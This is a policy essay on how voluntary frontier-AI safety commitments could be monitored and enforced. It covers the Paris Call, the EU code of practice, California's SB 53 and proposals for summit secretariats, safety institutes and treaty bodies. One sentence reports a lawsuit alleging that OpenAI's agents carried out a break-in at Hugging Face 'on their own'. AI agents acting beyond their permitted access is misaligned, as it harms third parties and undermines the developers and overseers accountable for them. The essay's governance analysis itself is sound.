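President Macron gave the Seoul commitments almost no attention at the February 2025 summit. On 9 November 2026 he hosted a smaller meeting in Paris entirely about the safety of advanced models, where participants signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The text credits the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process with laying "the groundwork" for cooperation, but does not review how well companies have kept to either.

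The signatories commit to complying strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, overseen by those authorities and with independent outside evaluation. The text identifies reviewers more clearly than any other recent voluntary pledge, but the commitment depends on a national authority having standards to enforce. The obvious authority for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would be American, and the United States did not sign.

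The developers' own promises are weaker. They promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that doesn't currently allow such evaluation could claim to be consistent with its existing practice. The promise to be able to shut a model down is firmer, and it covers training and internal use as well as public release.

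Signatories of the Paris Call also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings "in a standardized format to ensure comparability" and to create a shared public repository for them, which could have helped after Seoul. They set no date for either and name no one to run the repository. They also agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for serious incidents "would help".

Even the list of signatories is uncertain. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies, adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Some participants may have joined late, or one list may be wrong. The discrepancy is small, but a secretariat would normally prevent it, and monitoring a pledge requires knowing who made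 it.

Each list includes only five of the twenty Seoul signatories: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak to be effective, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Britain's latest contribution, a set of ten AI principles, came from Buckingham Palace. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together British, American and other leaders, then ran confidential discussions and published the principles on 4 December. Under them, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans must always control it, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

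The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". The foundation wants the principles to help people ask the right questions when AI raises new dilemmas. It announced no reporting process, reviewer or penalties, and LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

"AI must serve humanity" is a statement of values that an inspector could hardly certify, so it would be unfair to judge the principles as a failed version of the Seoul commitments. But companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI put their names to the principles, according to a BBC report that LaCasse cites, and got a royal reception and favourable publicity. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said engineers would still have to settle who is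 accountable at each stage of a system's life, monitor systems as they change, and be ready to intervene when things go wrong.

The king hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation". Two and a half years after the Seoul summit, British hosts were still collecting promises from many of the same companies without saying who would check whether the companies kept them.

### The EU's code of practice

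EU ministers gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the day Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments. Mandatory oversight of frontier developers was therefore politically possible that spring, at least for a bloc with a large market and a legislature that had spent three years on the law.

The act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

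The act is vague about how to do all this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they are obeying the act, while those that refuse have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both still have to comply with the act.

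The safety chapter requires a safety framework for models with systemic risk, much like the one promised at Seoul, and adds most of what the Seoul text leaves out. The company must send its framework to the Commission's AI Office within five working days of finalising it and review it at least once a year. It must normally submit a report on each new model by the day of release. A first report on a serious incident is due within two to fifteen days, with the two-day deadline applying to a major disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must also use independent outside evaluators unless it can't find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

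Companies still propose their own thresholds, as they do under the Seoul commitments, but the AI Office can judge those thresholds inadequate. It also sees more than the public, since companies only have to publish summaries, and only where that is needed to reduce risk. Mistral has published no framework for Seoul, but it signed the whole code, so the AI Office should have an unpublished framework from the company if one of its models counts as a systemic risk.

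The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The fine is for breaking the act, so the Commission can't fine a company that departs from the code but meets its legal duties in another way. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

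The Commission has had these powers for four months, too short a time to know how boldly it will use them. It may hesitate to withdraw an American model that many European businesses depend on. Still, the EU has a recipient and a reviewer for companies' reports, along with deadlines, a court and a penalty. Several of the companies that made looser promises in Seoul have signed its code.

### American state laws

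In September 2025, California governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed a lighter bill, SB 53. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must address much the same topics as the Seoul commitments: thresholds, safeguards, security, internal governance and any use of outside assessors. The law then requires the company to follow its framework.

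SB 53 puts little burden on a company that weakens its framework openly. The company can raise a threshold as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The California law also doesn't require an outside audit.

Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, they report to a suitable authority within 24 hours. They also regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public may never see. The law protects staff who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

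In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was similar, but British lawmakers had nowhere to take their complaint. Because California law requires OpenAI to follow its framework, the state's attorney general can investigate and a court can decide what the framework means.

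New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies the same $500 million test. Developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has already opened its register of large developers, so unlike the Seoul commitments, the law will have an official list of who has which obligations and to whom.

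Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Together with the White House pledge, the audit requirement may create steady work for AI auditors, who would then have a reason to agree on common standards.

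The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum fine of $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, for a single violation in California. A company that could gain a month on its competitors by skipping a safeguard might decide the fine is worth paying, although it would also have to explain itself in court. The revenue test leaves out smaller developers, including any that build a dangerous model before they have many customers.

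### Broken promises and consumer law

A company can face legal consequences in the United States for breaking a voluntary public promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "deceptive" business practices if it shows that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and important enough to affect their choices. The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their privacy policies. Facebook settled one such case in 2012, and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the settlement.

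The law would be easier to apply to some Seoul promises than to others. If a company told customers it had tested a model for dangerous capabilities and it hadn't, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary case. A promise to pause development would be much harder to enforce. The company could show that it had reserved the right to change its policy and had announced the change, as Anthropic did. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and many people who pay for a chatbot have never heard of a safety framework.

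A first offence usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company later violates it. The FTC must also choose to bring the case. Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

SB 53 deals with false statements more directly. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The state doesn't have to prove that any customer relied on the statement. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which should protect honest mistakes but not false claims to have run tests.

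Private plaintiffs are also trying to use SB 53, the new frontier AI law. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in, mainly under California's computer crime statute. According to Duball, the plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. If the court accepts this argument, SB 53 could help people harmed by a model somewhat, even when the attorney general decides not to sue.

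## Proposals for monitoring by a secretariat, safety institutes or a treaty body

Officials in Europe, California and New York can now check what AI companies do, but they apply the laws of their own jurisdictions. Nobody is responsible for checking whether all twenty signatories keep the promises they made in Seoul. Researchers have suggested giving that job, or a similar one, to a secretariat for the summits, the government institutes that already test AI models, or a new international organisation.

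The proposals share authors. Trager, Harack and colleagues designed the international organisation in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Robert Trager is also the senior author of the Oxford memo on the summits. Belfield co-wrote that memo and has argued separately for versions of all three ideas. These researchers' support for each other's plans is therefore not independent evidence that the plans would work.

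### A secretariat for the summits

Velasco and colleagues compared three ways of running the summit series. Under light coordination, the host does nearly all the work, perhaps with help from the previous and next hosts. This is cheap and lets a host respond quickly to events, but records can go missing between summits, and each new team has to learn the job. A hybrid secretariat would keep a small core team for several summits, while each host added its own staff, shaped the agenda and chose the guests. A formal secretariat would be a permanent office, independent of any host, with its own staff and budget. It would be best at tracking promises, but governments would have to negotiate its powers and funding, and whoever housed it might gain influence over it.

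They preferred the hybrid because it would preserve some institutional memory without taking the summit away from the host. It could also start small and grow as the summit series grew. Their example is the support the OECD gives the G20, which they admit has been controversial.

Velasco and colleagues wanted ministers and technical experts to meet between the annual summits, partly to track progress on earlier promises. These meetings would have given the core team an audience for its findings. They also proposed a steering committee of leading AI countries, which would set the agenda on advanced AI and leave other topics to the host. With such a committee, France could have held most of the summit it wanted in Paris and still had the companies' frameworks on the programme. The sixteen suggested members include the home governments of all twenty signatories, so China and the United Arab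 Emirates would have a say.

A secretariat like this would have no legal power over companies. Governments could create it with a paragraph in a summit declaration, and it would act on their instructions. They could also name it as the "appointed body" that may receive confidential details under paragraph VII, though companies would still decide what was appropriate to share. In practice, the secretariat would work mostly from published documents and answers to a questionnaire. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, another of Belfield's papers, suggests following up with companies between summits and making sure they are keeping their commitments, and these sources would be enough for that job.

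Governments would have to pay for the team every year, including years when they weren't hosting a summit. Velasco and colleagues list this as a drawback, but the sum should be modest. A handful of analysts would cost much less than the almost six million francs that Switzerland expects to spend on the Geneva summit.

If a company broke a promise, the secretariat could write to it, publish the reply or the lack of one, and raise the case at the next ministers' meeting. The memo proposes giving leading AI companies a place in the discussions on advanced AI, perhaps as observers. Governments could go further than the memo and penalize a company with no safety framework by withdrawing its place, but this would only work on companies that wanted to take part.

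The biggest obstacle is the hosts, who might lose interest if rules limited their control of the summit. To address this, Velasco and colleagues propose starting with a small team. This seems good enough for simple monitoring, since two or three people could keep a list of published frameworks without affecting how the host runs the summit. The proposal is less convincing if the team must also get ministers to discuss the list. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* argues that the summit has too many agendas to produce a meaningful agreement on governance, and that people should develop solutions in smaller settings first. The meetings between summits could be one such setting, if governments ever hold them.

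In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues published an update. The summit series had grown and had hosts lined up through 2028, but it still relied on "an ad hoc secretariat" and on agendas set by each host. They thought this limited its long-term effect on policy, and again argued for a more durable secretariat. Their original timetable had asked governments to name the next three hosts and start setting up the secretariat within six months, and governments have made good progress on the hosts.

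ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, was more optimistic, describing the summits as moving from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured process. This is true of their scheduling but not their staffing, since the host of the Geneva summit again appointed its own delegate, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Partnership on AI, a private body, has promised to track what participants agreed at each summit, which is the nearest substitute for a secretariat's follow-up work.

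### What safety institutes could learn

A secretariat that reads company websites can find out what a company has published, but not whether the company's security is as good as its framework requires or whether a new model has crossed a threshold. An AI safety institute might be able to find out both if companies gave it the right information at the right time.

Belfield proposes that a company disclose most of the information about a model before starting to train it. The company would report the expected dates, computing power and capabilities, identify the data centres and their owners, and describe the training data, including how much biological sequence data it contains. It would also explain how it planned to watch for risks during training, because a model can turn out more capable than its developer predicted.

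An institute could then compare these plans with what the company did, first when it tested the finished model and again when it released it. If a company had said outside testers would get eight weeks and then gave them two, the institute would know from the earlier statement that the plan had changed. Advance notice would also help an institute keep staff free for the test, which might have prevented some of the arguments in 2024 about how long British testing would take.

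Belfield considers three objections. Companies might find the reporting burdensome, but they already have all this information, and writing it up would cost very little compared with training the model. Publishing a data centre's location might help attackers, though the largest sites are increasingly obvious, and a company could tell only its home government. Competitors might also use the dates to time their own releases. Belfield takes this seriously and thinks companies and governments should weigh it against the benefit to schools, job centres and others who would like some warning. Telling a government in confidence avoids most of this problem and raises fewer competition law concerns than telling rivals.

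With this information and its own test results, an institute could check a framework's more demanding promises. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives the example of a framework requiring a certain level of security once a model reaches a certain capability. The institute would determine what the model could do and whether the company had reached the level of security it had promised for such a model. If several institutes agreed on the best way to run a test, their method would become a shared standard, which governments lacked in May 2024.

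### The case against turning an institute into a regulator

According to press reports in 2024, Britain's promised AI bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent public body. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper drawing on people from industry, universities and civil society, supported the institute's independence but warned against making it a regulator. It argued that companies cooperate with the institute because they see it as a trusted technical body, like Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and that regulatory powers would undermine this.

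The argument is a much stronger objection to letting the institute punish companies than to letting it check on them. Under the same paper's proposals, the institute could assess developers' safety frameworks where this advances scientific understanding. The paper also recommends that the institute pass relevant information to the public and to regulators, who could use it to hold developers to their safety commitments. One of its precedents is the National Data Guardian, an independent official who issues guidance on health data but leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner's Office. Similarly, the institute might report that a model had crossed its developer's threshold, and a separate regulator would decide what to do.

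This division of labour would protect the institute's reputation for fairness, but it might not protect its access to models. If the institute's findings can lead to a fine, a company has the same reason to keep the institute out, whoever imposes the fine. Parliament could make access compulsory, but American companies might then keep their best models out of Britain, a risk that worries Jonathan Reynolds.

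Dividing the work between two bodies could partly avoid this problem. A secretariat could review published frameworks, which requires no access, and take the blame for its reviews, while an institute ran only confidential tests. A company angry about its place on the secretariat's public list would then have little reason to punish the institute.

Taxpayers fund the British institute. The Tony Blair Institute put the government's allocation at £400 million until the end of the decade, compared with £10 million to help existing regulators build their AI capabilities. It saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to testing and monitoring, which many other regulated sectors already pay. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary payments, because a company could not withhold it from a tester that criticised it.

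### Institutes depend on their governments

Since most of the signatories are American, the American institute would matter most. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department changed its mission and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department made CAISI industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing and told it to concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also asked CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which could conflict with any role in helping foreign governments check on American companies.

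CAISI has continued to test models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and it had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The agreements cover five of the eleven American signatories.

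The following month, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out compulsory licences or approval, puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and leaves CAISI's parent agency with a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the new arrangement will use CAISI's tests or run alongside them. A company that wanted to share its plans with its home government under paragraph VII would first have to find out which office should receive them.

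The institutes also don't cover every signatory. The home governments of fifteen belonged to the international network of institutes when Velasco and colleagues listed its members in January 2025, and the other five signatories are Chinese or Emirati. Participants in the discussion that Brookings summarised generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes. They also suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell evaluators, which is close to Belfield's proposal.

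### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose checking governments instead of companies. States would set up an International AI Organization to agree on minimum standards and certify the countries whose laws and regulators met them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips.

Several existing organisations work roughly like this. The UN's aviation agency audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the UN has a similar body for shipping. The Financial Action Task Force assesses how well countries fight money laundering and publicly names those that fall short. An audit can also bring a country help. When the aviation agency's audit of Kyrgyzstan led to safety concerns in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

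Trager and colleagues suggest, as one possible set of standards, that countries require licences for large models, the firms that train them and big data centres. The organisation would get most of its information from national regulators. It could also monitor companies directly if their government asked, which would help countries that can't afford their own technical agency. Even a rich country might want this for credibility. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared its inspections to those of a lift company and doubted that people would trust a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift.

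The organisation's members would presumably pay for it, as they do for the aviation agency, though countries that shared its inspectors would save money at home. A company that broke the rules would face penalties from its own government, and a government that failed to act could lose its certificate.

Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement one of the conditions for certification. In most international agreements, each government is tempted to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under their proposal, a government that stopped enforcing the import ban would risk losing its own certification. They acknowledge that this could also work in reverse, because if one very large market left, others might follow.

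The import ban looks harder to apply than it did in 2023. Many companies now use AI to write software and design products, so a customs officer would struggle to tell which goods involved a model from an uncertified country. A certificate would also cover a whole country, so a careful company could lose its export markets because its government had failed to control a careless one. That might push careful companies to lobby for better regulation at home, but it would hurt them in the meantime.

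The organisation might not need a treaty. Trager and colleagues note that states could make it a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and companies. They point out that ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet domain names, began without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989, also began without one. Its secretariat sits at the OECD in Paris. China has belonged to the task force since 2007 without being an OECD member, which suggests that Chinese objections to an OECD secretariat for the AI summits might be overcome.

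### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Some governments might see an international inspectorate as a chance to learn what a rival's best companies can do. This is the most serious objection to a treaty body and the main reason Trager and colleagues would leave inspections to each company's own government. OpenAI would show its methods to American officials, and Zhipu.ai to Chinese ones. International staff would see only how well those officials inspected the companies.

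Some secrets could still leak through the standards. To decide how much computing power should trigger a licence, the organisation would need to know how efficiently the best developers train their models, which developers guard closely. Trager and colleagues reply that many useful standards don't require this knowledge, such as a test of whether a model gives instructions for a terrorist attack. The concern about leaks is real, even though two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which had an interest in keeping foreign inspectors out of its offices.

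Trager made a more limited proposal on an AI safety panel at the Seoul summit itself. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), he called for international reporting by AI developers and the companies that rent out computing power. Such reports could reveal a developer that had split a large training run between several countries to avoid scrutiny. He acknowledged that customers would worry about confidentiality and suggested reporting only metadata where possible, meaning facts about a computing job without its contents. Governments might need exceptions for national security.

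Belfield's version of a treaty body would go further and monitor companies and data centres itself, like the IAEA. Countries that make advanced chips would enforce the agency's rules by selling only to countries that followed them, under a second agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that this could work because very few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them, and because stockpiled chips soon go out of date.

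To protect secrets, much of the monitoring would happen remotely. An auditor could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip's failure to answer in time could indicate that it was busy with an unreported training run, without revealing anything about the work itself. This would not help decide whether a company's threshold for biological weapons was too loose, which is closer to what people argue about under the Seoul commitments. The plan also assumes that the most dangerous models will continue to need enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for the plan.

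Inspections also take a long time to negotiate. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its members agreed on a model for full inspections only in the early 1970s. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield expects an AI agency to take years or decades. Trager and colleagues hoped in August 2023 that governments could agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a global summit, which would have meant by the Seoul summit if the six months had started at Bletchley.

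### American and Chinese consent

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel whose figures Tanner and colleagues cite. An organisation that included neither country would cover roughly a tenth of that computing power.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack argue that a few major players could start the organisation and use trade to draw in the rest. That might work if the United States were among the founders. Without it, the members would have to threaten to stop buying American AI, which would hurt many of them more than it would hurt the United States.

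Belfield expected an agency made up of the United States and its allies, probably without China. The United States already leads Pax Silica, a group of two dozen signatories on chips and critical minerals, and any agreement on chip exports would need some of its members. But the group exists to secure supply chains, and a joint statement that the United States and 34 other countries signed at its June summit favoured growth. The US administration has ruled out compulsory licences at home, so it seems unlikely to ask an international body for them.

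China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish in Shanghai in July 2026. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments. If both powers continue to build separate groups, companies might one day face two monitors with different standards, though it is more likely that they would face none.

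A summit secretariat would require much less of the two governments, since neither would have to change a law or admit an inspector. But their companies would find the secretariat easier to ignore.

### The UN Secretary-General's call for a framework

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most prominent recent call for oversight. In September 2026 he warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful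 systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

Guterres told the Security Council the next day that the companies that build AI must be held accountable. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. He said countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

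This is a sensible list, and it would fill several of the gaps in the Seoul commitments. But it leaves open who would provide oversight and whether the framework would be binding. The UN's two new AI bodies could not provide that oversight as they stand. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings together all 193 member states, has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produces evidence, and its chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's work.

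Governments also want the UN to help them build AI capacity. The organisers of the first Global Dialogue collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and governments were the only group to rank this help first. Most other groups put safety first. The document from the Barbados summit likewise urged more investment in AI in poorer countries. This is a reasonable priority for a country with no AI developer of its own, but it means a framework every government can accept may include little about checking companies.

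Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. The New York meeting and the Geneva summit both fall within Guterres's one-year deadline. A written framework is possible by November 2027 but, judging by the IAEA's history, a working inspectorate is not.

### How each body would handle the two companies

As before, Company A has published nothing, and Company B has loosened its biological threshold just enough for its next model to pass. The table is based on a hybrid secretariat, an institute with voluntary access to models, and an organisation that certifies countries.

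| Body | What it could find out about Company A | What it could do about Company A | What it could find out about Company B | What it could do about Company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit secretariat | That the deadline passed without a framework | Ask for an explanation, name the company and tell ministers | What changed between the two versions, and the reasons given | Publish a comparison and ask further questions |
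| Safety institute | The same, and whether the company's models are advanced enough for the commitments to apply | Report to the public or its own government | Whether the new model would have crossed the old threshold, if the company allows testing | Warn the company and its own government, but not block the release |
| Organisation that certifies countries | Whether the company's home country requires a framework and enforces the rule | Withhold the country's certificate | Whether the national regulator reviewed the change | Require the country to enforce a minimum standard, if one exists |

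Company A would be the easiest case for the secretariat, because one member of staff could find that the framework was missing the day after the deadline and write to the company that same day. The secretariat would have more difficulty if Company A replied that its models were too weak to count as frontier AI. An institute could test this claim without Company A's permission by comparing a model the company already sells with the leading ones. The two bodies would therefore be more useful together than alone.

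Belfield's early disclosures would help most with Company B. If the company told an institute in January that it expected its next model to come close to the biological threshold, and then raised the threshold in March, the dates wouldn't prove that it did so to keep the model below the limit, since new research might have justified the change. But the institute would know what to ask before the release, and Company B would find it harder to say that the timing was a coincidence. A secretariat with only the two published versions could not connect the change to the model.

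An organisation that certifies countries would probably learn about Company B only when it next audited the company's home government, long after the model went on sale. Its advantage is that it could apply an international standard in place of Company B's own threshold, such as a ban on releasing any model that gives a biology graduate substantial help with a pathogen. Company B would still comply if the standard only required companies to have thresholds.
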